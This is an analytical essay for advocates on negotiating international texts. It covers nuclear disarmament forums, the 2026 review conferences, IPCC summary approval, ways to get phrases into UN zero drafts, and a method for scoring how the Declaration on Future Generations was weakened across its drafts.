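A chair's summary is an easy way to get strong wording published, but it commits nobody. In Vienna, Austria therefore added its own pledge, "solely in her national capacity, and without binding any other participant". It promised to work with others to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". More than 120 states eventually joined what became known as the Humanitarian Pledge. This method suits an advocate who has one committed government and no majority yet. Other states can decline to join a pledge, as they can decline to sign an AI summit declaration, but they cannot insist on changing the pledge first.

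The United States came to Vienna "to listen" and said it did not support a ban or a fixed timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. At the 2015 NPT conference, Austria spoke for more than 150 states and said it was in the interest of humanity's survival that nuclear weapons "are never used again, under any circumstances". Two days later, Australia spoke for 26 states, including several US allies, and used milder wording, saying that "nuclear war must never occur". Finland, Georgia, Iceland and Japan joined both statements.

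The two sentences sound alike. Any government can say that it opposes nuclear war, but one that relies on nuclear deterrence cannot comfortably rule out every use of the weapons.

The 2015 conference ended without an agreed document, and supporters of a ban turned to the General Assembly, where they could win a vote. In August 2016, a working group in Geneva recommended that negotiations begin the next year, and Reaching Critical Will (2016), a disarmament campaign, counted at least 107 states in support. The Assembly voted for the negotiations that December. The negotiating conference followed the Assembly's rules, so no single state could block the result.

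On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did almost all the countries under American nuclear protection. The Netherlands was the only NATO member that took part.

With those states absent, the humanitarian wording survived intact. The United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), dated 22 May, repeated the concern about "any use" and mentioned "grave implications for human survival" and for "the health of future generations". A revised draft from the United Nations (2017) changed the last phrase to "the health of current and future generations", and the final text from the United Nations (2017) kept the change. This added people alive now without removing anyone, so it did not dilute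 the wording. The treaty's preamble, in the copy published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, also mentions the risks to "current and future generations" in a paragraph on education.

Neither passage creates a duty. The protection comes from the operative articles, which do not mention future generations. *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (Africanews, 2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief as saying that the treaty prohibits developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. If every nuclear-armed state obeyed those articles, people in 2150 would be safer whether or not the preamble mentioned them. An advocate with limited influence might therefore focus on the prohibition.

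### Two review conferences in 2026

The prohibition treaty took effect in January 2021. By December 2026 it had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined. The NPT held a review conference in New York in April and May that year, and the prohibition treaty held one there at the start of December.

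At the NPT conference, the draft from the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, shrank from 13 pages to eight. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals or rely on them less. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists some of the language that negotiators removed or weakened, including language on the urgency of disarmament, criticism of bigger arsenals, and a successor to New START, the expired treaty that had limited American and Russian weapons.

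The phrase from 2010 was also dropped. According to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), an early draft still referred to "any use", the third to "the use", and the fourth to "nuclear war". Sethi and Samudra read "nuclear war" as implying that some use of nuclear weapons could be acceptable if it fell short of war. Mexico objected that the evidence of humanitarian catastrophe came from two bombs and thousands of tests, none of which was a nuclear war.

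Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, attributes the change to Russian pressure. Whoever wanted the change could have defended it as agreed language, since the treaty's preamble already refers to nuclear war and Australia's group had used similar words in 2015. Agreed language protects a phrase less well when an opponent can also cite agreed language for different wording.

A large majority can sometimes keep wording in a consensus forum. The United States tried to remove language supporting the nuclear test ban treaty, and Flatoff and Kimball credit the many states that favour the treaty with keeping that language in the final draft. The success had no effect, however, because the conference never adopted the draft.

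The immediate obstacle was a paragraph saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on naming Iran, while Iran refused to be named and wanted the text to condemn attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and did not ask for a decision. It was the third review conference in a row to end without consensus.

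The states could in theory have voted. *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) includes draft rules that allow a vote on matters of substance once efforts at consensus have failed. The president first delays the vote for 48 hours to seek agreement. The text then needs a two-thirds majority of those voting, which must include more than half of the states taking part. But the nuclear-weapon states could have ignored a document adopted over their objections, and the NPT is the only treaty that commits all five of them to pursue nuclear disarmament.

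The prohibition treaty's conference had an easier time. Its parties agreed by consensus to challenge the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence and to stigmatise the possession of nuclear weapons, ABC Color reported. Neither commitment could have survived in an NPT text. But the parties were more cautious about spending their own money than about criticising other governments' weapons. They put off an international trust fund for victims and for cleaning up contaminated land, and agreed instead on a programme to match affected communities with voluntary offers of help, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

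A proposal asking nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons went to three forums within about a year. In autumn 2025, Mexico took a resolution on it to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where a majority can adopt a text. At the NPT conference, the idea had broad support, including from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. But Russia called the reference unnecessary, Sethi and Samudra report, and the language was dropped. The prohibition treaty's parties then made the same request in December, with none of the nine nuclear-armed states present.

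Supporters of the prohibition treaty say it influences states that have not joined. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told reporters that Britain had opened an inquiry into its nuclear test veterans the week before the conference, and that France had expanded compensation for test victims while the conference was under way. She said both governments knew the issue mattered at the conference. The timing may reflect the treaty's influence, but veterans and victims have also campaigned at home for years, and neither measure reduces a nuclear arsenal.

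The evidence on the weapons themselves is discouraging. Sethi and Samudra put China's growth at roughly a hundred new warheads a year since 2023, and Rauf says all five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT are modernising their forces. Nobody knows what they would have done without the prohibition treaty. The NPT's consensus texts have not restrained them much either. In 2000 the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and in 2026 they refused to reaffirm it. In its closing statement, the United States said the NPT was "not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

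### When experts write and governments approve

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate research. Its scientists write a long report and a short Summary for Policymakers. Governments comment on the drafts in writing, then their delegations meet the scientists for several days to go through the summary line by line.

Delegates propose changes to a sentence, and the authors say whether the new version still matches the underlying report. If the delegates cannot agree, the chair usually sends the sentence to a smaller group to look for wording everyone can accept. The rules let a government record a dissenting view, but the participants try hard to avoid that. The governments accept the long report as a whole, without negotiating its sentences.

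The authors can reject a sentence that contradicts the report, but they cannot force governments to approve one that agrees with it. Distortion therefore tends to happen through omission.

This happened in Berlin in April 2014, when governments reviewed the summary from Working Group III, which covers ways to limit climate change. Figures in the draft showed emissions growth by countries' income group. Some governments objected, and the figures were removed from the summary, though the material stayed in the longer report. The 1992 climate convention had given developed and developing countries different duties, and governments were about to negotiate a new agreement in Paris. Grouping countries by income drew attention to fast-growing economies such as China. This was ordinary politicisation, because delegates could accept every number in a figure and still fear that it would be used against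 them in Paris.

Researchers who had helped write the report gave different accounts in the journal *Science* that July. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss and wanted researchers to develop better ways of categorising countries. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha took the objections more seriously, because a choice about how to present data can have political consequences even if the data are correct. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and his colleague Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. They thought facts and values were too entangled for scientists to settle such questions alone.

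Dubash and his colleagues rightly point out that a chart of total emissions by income group and a chart of emissions per person can both be accurate and still suggest different culprits. That is a reason to show more than one chart, but the governments left all the income groupings out of the summary.

Governments also cut the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a lead author of the chapter it was based on, complained in an open letter that they had removed almost 75% of the text because they could all agree only on wording that made none of them uncomfortable.

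Berlin was atypical in this respect. In a 2016 study in *Science Advances*, Katharine Mach and colleagues found that the summaries in that round of reports grew by 17% to 53% during government review and approval. Length is a poor measure of strength, since qualifications also add words, but the growth is evidence against the idea that governments mainly cut. Approval can improve a summary's explanations and still remove its most politically sensitive findings.

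The method can also fail completely. In 2025 governments could not agree on a summary of the *Global Environment Outlook*, the UN Environment Programme's main assessment, after disputes over fossil fuels and other issues. The programme published the scientists' report without a summary. Because the experts' findings did not need the governments' approval, this was a better result than a failed treaty conference, which leaves a draft with no status.

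Expert approval suits statements of fact. An advocate could use it to establish that a nuclear war might cause famine in countries far from the fighting, and governments that had approved that statement would find it awkward to deny later. It is much less suitable for commitments, because scientists have no authority to promise that a government will disarm or pay for food reserves. States have to negotiate those commitments with each other.

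### How to choose

The choice of where to negotiate depends first on whose conduct has to change. For nuclear war, nine governments have to change theirs, above all the two with the largest arsenals. For food reserves against a volcanic winter, each country that acts protects some people even if others do nothing, so a text among willing states is useful from the start. Engineered pandemics are harder, because an outbreak from one careless country can spread to all the others.

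An advocate then has to ask whether the governments that matter will attend and whether they will agree to anything. Attendance alone achieves little. The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, all parties to the treaty, used their place in the negotiation to weaken the text. But a forum without them can affect their behaviour only indirectly, through public opinion, allies, investors or the courts.

The last step is to compare a weaker text that includes those governments with a stronger one that does not. It helps to write the comparison down. Suppose the strong wording would have an effect of 1 if every relevant state accepted it. Let *p* be the chance that a consensus forum adopts anything, and *k* the share of the effect that remains after negotiators have weakened the wording. Let *s* be the share that a voted text achieves without the key states, and assume that its supporters are sure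 to win the vote. The consensus forum is the better choice if

*p* × *k* > *s*.

To use invented figures, if consensus talks have a 50% chance of agreement (*p*) and the agreed text keeps 30% of the full effect, the expected effect is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A voted text would be the better choice if it achieved more than 15% of the full effect. If *p* is only 20%, that threshold falls to 6%. After three failures in a row, a high *p* would be hard to defend for the 2031 NPT conference.

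Nobody can measure these numbers, but they help identify where people disagree. Supporters of the prohibition treaty think *s* is substantial because they believe stigma influences governments that haven't joined. Critics think *s* is close to zero, and many of them also overestimate *k* because they treat a government's signature as a change in policy.

The value of *k* can even be negative. Had the NPT parties adopted the final draft in May 2026, "nuclear war" would have replaced "any use" as the most recent agreed wording, and the nuclear-weapon states could have cited it. Because the conference failed, the 2010 phrase is still the latest that all the parties have accepted. Supporters of strong wording should therefore decide before the last night of a negotiation which version would be worse than no text.

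| Method | Who can weaken the wording | Main danger | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any state willing to hold out | A text so weak that it sets a bad precedent, or no text | Commitments that need the most powerful states |
| Vote | The states whose votes make up the majority | The states that matter are absent or ignore the result | Prohibitions, and norms that can build up over time |
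| Expert approval | Governments, mainly by deleting sentences | Politically sensitive findings disappear from the summary | Statements about how large a risk is and how it works |
| Chair's summary or national pledge | Only its author | It commits nobody else | Putting new wording into circulation |

An advocate can use more than one method. The humanitarian initiative took a phrase from a consensus document, added evidence at three conferences, used a pledge to gather supporters, and only then went to a vote. This order helped because the nuclear-weapon states had themselves accepted the 2010 phrase, so when Austria quoted it, they could not easily dismiss it as the language of campaigners.

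Going back to consensus after a vote is harder. Rauf says France resisted even a neutral mention of the prohibition treaty at the 2026 NPT conference, although a factual reference stayed in the final draft. A government that is outvoted on a phrase can come to distrust it wherever it appears next. An advocate who expects to need the nuclear-armed states later should therefore try to get the most important phrase into a consensus text first, while those states still find it harmless.

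## Getting the wording into the first draft

The months before the zero draft are valuable to an advocate because only a few people are writing the text, and a phrase they include stays there unless a delegation objects to it. If the co-facilitators leave a phrase out, a government has to propose it and all the others have to accept it.

Under consensus, a government that strongly dislikes a phrase can keep it out of the final text even if the phrase was in the first draft. Being in the first draft should therefore help most with phrases that nobody feels strongly about. Many governments probably don't feel strongly about phrases expressing concern for people who will live in 2150.

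### Does drafting first help?

Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, model consensus as a choice between supporting a proposal, standing aside and blocking it. Let *h* be how much a state likes the proposal, with a negative number meaning dislike. Taking any public position costs the state Δ, blocking costs it a further *c*, and it gains *b* whenever the group reaches a decision at all. The state speaks in favour only if *h* is greater than Δ. Its immediate gain from blocking, compared with keeping quiet, is

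−*h* − Δ − *c* − *b*,

and it blocks only if this exceeds what it expects to lose in future cooperation.

In one illustration, Δ is 0.5, *c* is 0.25 and *b* is 0.5. A state then speaks up only if *h* is above 0.5 and blocks only if *h* is below −1.25, or lower still if it worries about future cooperation. Suppose every state's *h* for a sentence is between −1 and 0.4. With these same views, the states would keep the sentence if it were already in the draft, because nobody would object, but would not add it if it were missing, because nobody would propose it. This assumes that proposing a sentence is at least as burdensome as supporting one.

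The numbers are only illustrative. Objecting to one sentence in a closed meeting is much easier than blocking a whole decision, so the range in which states keep quiet is narrower in practice. The advantage is limited in the model too, because the least willing member determines what can pass, however many others are in favour.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina also studied papers that governments had submitted to the annual Antarctic Treaty meetings since 1991. They compared 366 proposals. At the meeting where each was submitted, states adopted 80% of the proposals to revise an existing arrangement, but only 38% of those for something new. Many revisions may simply have been less ambitious. A zero draft also differs from an existing arrangement, because nothing remains of it if the talks fail. The comparison is therefore better evidence for building on agreed language than for drafting first.

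More direct evidence comes from the UN Security Council, where the state that drafts a resolution and leads the talks on it is called the penholder. *Speech is silver, resolutions are gold* (Knapp, 2026) compared 15,000 speeches on humanitarian emergencies with the Council's resolutions and checked the method through 74 interviews with diplomats. Resolutions were more likely to reflect their penholders' preferences, but holding the Council's presidency brought no systematic benefit. This is a correlation, and a state that volunteers to draft may already care more about the subject. The study also measured influence by similarity of wording, which would probably miss a change from "rights" to "opportunity".

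Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026) describes the advantage of writing the first draft. France, Britain and the United States draft most of the Council's texts. They used to agree on many drafts with China and Russia before showing them to the ten elected members, who objected to this practice. In February 2025 the United States alone drafted a resolution on the war in Ukraine that did not mention Ukraine's territorial integrity or Russia's full-scale invasion. This disappointed the Council's five European members, who abstained, but the resolution passed with ten votes.

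*Is There a First-Drafter Advantage in M&A?*, a study of company mergers, found little or no advantage on terms that are easy to price, such as the fee for abandoning a deal. Drafting first was associated with better results on complex terms that lawyers mostly negotiate among themselves. The comparison is loose, because a merger has two sides and the Assembly has 193 members. Still, writing the first draft would probably help more with a definition or a principle than with a new salaried post, which finance ministries will notice.

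Not every state wants to draft. The 2026 conference paper *Why not hold the pen?* notes that Russia and China draft hardly any Security Council resolutions, and suggests that states may avoid drafting to save effort or to escape blame if talks fail. A busy delegation may therefore welcome a well-prepared paragraph from an advocate.

### Finding and citing agreed language

UNITAR, the UN's training institute, tells facilitators in its training slides, *Drafting of Resolutions, negotiation and submission process*, to build the zero draft from agreed language, show the sources and explain anything new. It adds that negotiation starts before the first meeting, in talks with the main players. An advocate who supplies a sentence with its source does some of the facilitator's work.

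The search takes five steps:

1. Look for the exact phrase in the UN's Official Document System or Digital Library, and try older vocabulary such as "mankind" and "succeeding generations".
2. Keep only texts that states adopted. General Assembly resolutions have symbols beginning with A/RES. A report by the Secretary-General may contain the same words without any government having accepted them.
3. Check who accepted the text and with what reservations. The United States joined the consensus on the 1992 Rio Declaration but put on record that it still opposed a "right to development", which appears in Principle 3.
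4. Read the whole sentence, because the phrase may apply only to one subject.
5. Cite the symbol and paragraph, for example "A/RES/70/1, paragraph 53", which mentions passing the torch to future generations.

Under United Nations (2018) guidelines, delegations drafting a resolution that follows an earlier one should download the adopted text and work from it. Copying earlier wording is therefore normal practice, and advocates do not need to disguise it.

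UNITAR also suggests putting each new idea in a separate paragraph to make it easier to consider. This works well for an idea that delegations would accept on its own. But a separate paragraph is also easier to delete, so a short reference to extinction may be safer inside a sentence that delegations already want.

The table lists the main precedents. The General Assembly adopted the 1978 document by consensus at a special session on disarmament.

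| Year | Text | Exact words | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | UN Charter, preamble | "to save succeeding generations from the scourge of war" | Every member state accepts it, but it covers only war |
| 1972 | Stockholm Declaration on the environment, Principle 1 | "to protect and improve the environment for present and future generations" | A "solemn responsibility", limited to the environment |
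| 1978 | Final Document on disarmament, paragraph 11 | "an unprecedented threat of self-extinction" | It names extinction, but attributes the threat to weapons |
| 1992 | Rio Declaration, Principle 3 | "developmental and environmental needs of present and future generations" | Needs, tied to the right to development |
| 1992 | UN climate convention, Article 3 | "for the benefit of present and future generations of humankind" | A treaty, though the verb is "should" |
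| 1997 | UNESCO Declaration, Article 3 | "should strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind" | The closest to a general duty to prevent extinction |
| 2015 | 2030 Agenda, preamble | "support the needs of the present and future generations" | A recent text from all UN members, about the planet's resources |

None of these passages gives rights to future generations. The co-facilitators wrote "rights" into the Declaration's zero draft in 2024, but they could not cite these passages to defend the word, and it was gone by Rev.1.

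An advocate concerned about extinction can also cite UNESCO's preamble, which describes "the very existence of humankind" as under threat without limiting the threat to nuclear war. This precedent has a weakness, because UNESCO is a separate organisation and the United States was not a member in 1997. An American delegate could fairly say that his government never agreed to the words.

### What earlier proposals lost

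Malta had an early success with this kind of language in 1988, when it raised the issue of climate at the General Assembly, which adopted a resolution on protecting the climate "for present and future generations of mankind". During preparations for the 1992 Rio conference, Malta proposed a guardian to represent future generations in international bodies. States kept the reference to future generations in the Rio Declaration, which required very little of them, but did not create the guardian, who might have criticised them.

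The UNESCO text began as an attempt to establish rights. The oceanographer Jacques Cousteau had campaigned for a bill of rights for future generations, and in 1994 a meeting of experts in La Laguna, in the Canary Islands, produced a declaration of their human rights. In 1997 UNESCO's member states instead adopted a Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations. The legal objection that people who do not yet exist cannot hold rights does not apply to duties, because a government can owe a duty even if no one can claim it.

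Replacing rights with responsibilities weakened the text by the usual measure, because nobody can bring a claim under a responsibility owed to no identifiable person. But responsibilities may work better for extinction. A generation that let humanity die out would have failed in the duty that Article 3 expresses, even though there would be no later people whose rights it had violated.

The next attempt came at Rio+20, the UN's 2012 conference on sustainable development. Campaigners including the World Future Council, a German foundation, wanted a High Commissioner for Future Generations. They got the idea into the zero draft, in which states would agree to "further consider" an ombudsperson or High Commissioner. In the final text, states instead invited the Secretary-General to report on intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations.

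Inclusion in the zero draft didn't save the High Commissioner post, and the wording was already weak, since "further consider" would have committed states only to another discussion. But the 2013 report kept the proposal under discussion by listing a High Commissioner and a special envoy among several options. Eight years later, the Secretary-General proposed an envoy again. An advocate whose proposed institution is about to be cut should try to get a report on it, because officials can then develop the idea without another negotiation.

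The Rio+20 submissions could also help advocates find allies. Stakeholder Forum, an organisation that works on public participation in UN talks, built a database showing which organisations had expressed interest in each of 97 key terms. An advocate could use a similar index of governments' inputs to decide which delegation to approach first.

### From *Our Common Agenda* to the zero drafts

In their September 2020 declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, states asked the Secretary-General to recommend ways to carry out their shared commitments. He responded a year later with *Our Common Agenda*. It proposed a Declaration on Future Generations, an envoy for future generations, a new role for the largely inactive Trusteeship Council on their behalf, and regular reports on global risks. It also called for work to define extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. The states' request had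 allowed the Secretariat to put its own ideas before governments.

The United Nations' *Issues Paper on the Intergovernmental Process for the Declaration on Future Generations* records that in June 2022 the President of the Assembly appointed the ambassadors of the Netherlands and Fiji as co-facilitators. They produced a paper on possible elements that September. In March 2023 Jamaica replaced Fiji, and the Secretary-General published his policy brief, *To Think and Act for Future Generations*, with further arguments for a declaration and an envoy. The co-facilitators held three discussions with states in March and April and then consulted regional groups.

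States wanted more time, partly because they were preparing for the September 2023 summit on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. So the co-facilitators proposed nine principles in their June paper and left the negotiation to the following year. The first principle quotes the Charter's "succeeding generations". The sixth mentions the "survival" of generations to come but links it to the environment. The eighth calls for investment in the ability to forecast and prepare for "global shocks", the closest the list comes to catastrophic risk in general.

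The paper's second principle already used milder wording on rights: "preserving the ability for future generations to enjoy these rights". The zero draft of March 2024 was bolder, but states returned to "ability" within about two months. The co-facilitators had apparently judged more accurately in 2023 what wording states would accept.

An advocate who waited for the zero draft was at least nine months late. By June 2023 the co-facilitators had heard from states and chosen their main subjects, which did not include extinction.

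Competition over the Pact was much greater. Delegations submitted at least 80 inputs, totalling about 620 pages, according to the United Nations' *Presentation of the Zero Draft of the Pact for the Future* (2024), the letter that accompanied the draft on 26 January. Outside contributions added several thousand pages. The co-facilitators counted nearly 500 of these contributions, and Global Policy Watch counted over 500.

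Delegations' inputs had a higher status than those of other contributors. The co-facilitators called the delegations' written and oral inputs "the basis for the zero draft". They thanked the other contributors and invited delegations to read the relevant material, which was to go online by the end of January, when the zero draft was already out.

Later access was limited too. The virtual consultation for outside groups ended at 1 p.m. on 21 February, and states began reading the draft paragraph by paragraph that afternoon. A delegate who heard a good suggestion in the morning had very little time to clear it with their government. A formal amendment takes longer, because under the Assembly's rules, reproduced in UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), delegations should normally have a written copy at least a day before they discuss it.

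### Who supplied the wording

In May 2021 Clarissa Rios Rojas, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told a UN forum that her centre studied events that could cause human extinction. She asked governments to create offices for managing future risks from technology. Four months later, *Our Common Agenda* recommended more work on foresight. Many other people had been asking for that, so the timing is weak evidence that existential-risk researchers influenced the report.

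Maxime Stauffer, co-founder of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, was the lead author of the UN disaster risk office's 2023 briefing note on catastrophic and existential hazards. Day cited the note in his paper for the Summit of the Future to support the point that the UN system is poorly prepared for such risks. The citation documents the institute's influence on the discussion around the summit, but it is not evidence that the institute supplied any sentence of the Declaration.

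Day also reported that some version of "we need an IPCC for existential risks" was very common in the consultations he had attended over two years, but he thought that most of the boldest proposals remained in academic centres and had not reached leaders. Both observations can be true, because people who attend consultations on long-term risk are more likely than ministers to have heard of such proposals.

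The researchers' influence is harder to trace in the Pact itself. In its opening paragraphs, unlike in the Declaration, states say they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks". The researchers may have helped bring this vocabulary into use, but the Secretary-General had used it in 2021, and island states often call climate change existential. According to Global Policy Watch, the co-facilitators had also wanted an opening with "less UN speak", and this would have made unfamiliar words easier to include. In their January letter, they did not say whose inputs had led to particular phrases.

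A group can show that it influenced wording if a draft adopts an unusual phrase from its submission that appears in no earlier UN text, or if a drafter confirms that the phrase came from the group. A dated submission and a similar idea in the draft make influence possible but don't establish it. When a group tells its donors that it "helped shape" a text, that may be true, but it is still only a claim. Closed meetings make such claims hard to check and also prevent groups that did supply wording from proving it.

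The best-known public appeal was the Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership*, issued in February 2024 with the Elders, a group of former political leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. It covers climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. The signatories, 2,672 of them on one copy, asked governments to restart arms control talks, agree on a pandemic treaty and build global governance for AI. They mentioned the Summit of the Future but suggested no wording for the Pact, whose zero draft was already out.

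The letter may still have been useful. Former presidents can call current ones, and a delegation is more likely to defend a sentence if its minister has heard of the issue. But no phrase in the drafts has a visible connection to the letter, and a co-facilitator who agreed with all of it would still have had to draft the wording themselves.

### The ways in compared

| Route | Cost to the advocate | Timing | Evidence of effect |
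|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat report | High: years of contact with officials, who may need a request from states | One to three years before the zero draft | Strong for launching the Declaration, weak for individual phrases |
| Friendly delegation | Medium: staff time and trust, while the delegation spends goodwill | Before the deadline for inputs, and again during the readings | The best for wording: delegations' inputs were the stated basis of the Pact's draft |
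| Written submission | Low: a few days' work | Before the deadline for inputs | Weak: nearly 500 groups competed, and nobody has traced which phrases survived |
| Open letter | Medium: finding well-known signatories takes time | At any time, though it cannot respond to each new draft | None for wording, but it may get a minister's attention |

A small organisation will usually do best to prepare one sentence, with its source, and take it to a delegation several months before the zero draft. It can also send the sentence as a written submission with almost no extra effort. The choice of delegation matters because Cuba's delegate complained at the January presentation that the main think tanks and largest NGOs were "overwhelmingly in the Global North". A proposal from a British research centre that reaches the co-facilitators through Britain will reinforce that complaint. If Ghana or Jamaica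 proposes the sentence because its own officials find it useful, other developing countries will have less reason to distrust it. The sponsoring delegation will also be more willing to defend it in the readings, from which the research centre is excluded.

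## Comparing drafts to see what was lost

Once the readings begin, an organisation outside the room can follow its sentence only by comparing the published drafts. Software will highlight every edit, but it marks a moved comma the same way as a deleted right, and it fails to match paragraphs that have moved. Paragraphs moved often in 2024. For example, the sentence about thriving in prosperity was paragraph 13 of the Declaration in the zero draft and Rev.1, paragraph 14 in Rev.2 and Rev.3, and the third guiding principle in the adopted text.

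### A method for scoring changes

An advocate can choose about ten phrases in advance and record the same six facts about each one in every draft:

1. Place: whether the phrase is in the preamble, a principle, a commitment or an instruction to somebody.
2. Verb: what states do, from "decide" down to "take note".
3. Holder of the duty: who must act and, if the phrase mentions a right, whose right it is.
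4. Scope: which people, countries or hazards it covers.
5. Deadline: a date, a session of the Assembly, or nothing.
6. Follow-up: who checks, and how often.

The next step is to mark each change as weaker, stronger or neutral. A change to a commitment is weaker if a government could now do something that would have broken the old wording, stronger if the new wording rules out more, and neutral if a government could behave in exactly the same way under both. A preamble commits nobody, so a change there is weaker if the text claims less than before. A change that improves the verb but narrows the scope deserves two marks. Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because a lost adverb would count as much as a lost right.

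The commitment on health shows why the third fact needs care. In the zero draft, states would "guarantee the rights of future generations to the highest standard of health". Rev.1 changed this to the "highest attainable standard of physical and mental health". Adding "attainable" is a neutral change, though it looks like a loss, because it is the usual wording in human rights treaties. Rev.2 weakened "guarantee" to "protect". Rev.3 removed "of future generations" after "right" and instead ended the sentence with a promise to "promote well-being for present and future generations".

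A search for "future generations" would still have found that paragraph. But suppose a government lets its farmers overuse antibiotics until the drugs stop working. Under Rev.2, a critic could accuse it of failing to protect a right of later patients, but under Rev.3 only of doing too little for their well-being.

### The Declaration in five texts

The table covers the United Nations' zero draft, Rev.1, Rev.2, Rev.3 and the adopted Declaration. The last column compares the zero draft with the adopted Declaration.

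| Phrase | Zero draft | Rev.1 | Rev.2 | Rev.3 | Adopted | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving in prosperity | "rights", "guaranteed" | "ability", "guaranteed" | "opportunity", "ensured" | As Rev.2 | As Rev.2 | Weaker |
| Right to health | Future generations hold it; "guarantee" | Future generations hold it; "guarantee" | Future generations hold it; "protect" | No holder named; "protect" | As Rev.3 | Weaker |
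| What states owe | "obligations to future generations" | "obligations" | "pledge" | "pledge" | "pledge" | Weaker |
| Effect of conduct today | "exponentially" | "exponentially" | "exponentially" | Absent | Absent | Weaker |
| Neglected risks | They "will compound harm to future generations" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Weaker |
| Nuclear weapons | Absent | Absent | Absent | "seeking a safer world without nuclear weapons" | Absent | Neutral |
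| Special envoy | "Encourage" | "Encourage" | "Request" | "Take note" of the proposal | As Rev.3 | Weaker |
| Review meeting | Optional; review every [five years] | As zero draft | Optional; every five years | One meeting, in the session opening in September 2028 | As Rev.3 | Stronger on certainty, weaker on repetition |
| Report | Optional; annual | Optional; annual | Optional; [periodic] | One report, for that meeting | As Rev.3 | Stronger on certainty, weaker on repetition |
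| Preparing for global shocks | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Neutral |
| "Existential" or "catastrophic" risk | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Nothing to mark |

The last row matters most to an advocate worried about extinction. No published draft of the Declaration contained these words, so comparing drafts cannot show whether they were lost before the first one. The closest the Declaration comes is its promise to invest in preparing for "future global shocks" and to use foresight to avoid and mitigate risks. This promise survived every revision, but the drafters added "crises" in Rev.2 and "challenges" in Rev.3, which widened its scope and made it easier to satisfy with preparations for ordinary emergencies.

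### Whose rights disappeared

The zero draft described future generations as having rights in three places: the sentence on prosperity, the sentence on health, and a paragraph on partnerships that mentioned their "needs, interests and rights". The prosperity and partnerships references were removed in Rev.1. The reference to their right to health remained until Rev.3.

States had not turned against rights in general, since Rev.3 added a reference to the right to development, a long-standing priority of developing countries, to the principle on human rights. In the paragraph on Indigenous Peoples, Rev.2 called for their "full, equal and meaningful participation" in decisions. Rev.3 reduced this to "opportunities for participation", much as the right to thrive had become an opportunity. But the adopted text includes a "right to participation in decision-making in matters which would affect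 their rights", qualified by "as determined by law".

That wording closely follows the UN's 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, and it replaced an opportunity with a right within six weeks of Rev.3. The results probably differed partly because Indigenous Peoples had an adopted text to cite and living representatives who could object, while future generations had neither. No public document gives the negotiators' reasons.

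Agreed language had the opposite effect on climate justice. In the zero draft, states would "guarantee" it. In Rev.1 they were "noting the importance of the concept", and from Rev.2 onwards it was important only "for some". The final phrase comes almost word for word from the preamble of the 2015 Paris Agreement. Advocates who ask for more than states have accepted before should expect opponents to offer the older wording as a compromise.

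### Harm, duty and "exponentially"

In the zero draft, states acknowledged that the challenges facing them would "compound harm to future generations" if neglected, and were "now more foreseeable than in the past". Rev.1 omitted both statements. It also replaced a commitment to meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their needs" with a promise to establish "a more prosperous foundation for future generations". The original commitment was close to the best-known definition of sustainable development, from the UN's Brundtland Commission in 1987.

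Each of these changes replaced or removed an admission that people alive now can damage the future. The new commitment is weaker than the old limit because a government can build a prosperous foundation in one area while doing serious harm in another. But the advocate has to search the whole document before recording a total loss. All five texts introduce the guiding principles with a promise that states will protect the interests of later generations while dealing with present demands. From Rev.1 onwards, the promise covers those generations' "needs and interests", which is a small gain.

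The change from "obligations" to "pledge" is harder to judge. Rev.1 referred to obligations in the Rio Declaration, but the declaration is not legally binding, so a careful lawyer might have preferred "pledge" for accuracy. The mark is still "weaker", because breaking an obligation exposes a government to a more serious accusation than breaking a pledge. The likely reason for a change belongs in a separate note, so that the scorer is not tempted to excuse the change because its motive was respectable.

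*Pact for the Future Rev-2 (Part 3)* (2024), a draft-by-draft comparison published during the talks, reports a similar change in the Pact, where Rev.2 replaced states' "duty" with a "commitment" in the introduction to the peace and security chapter.

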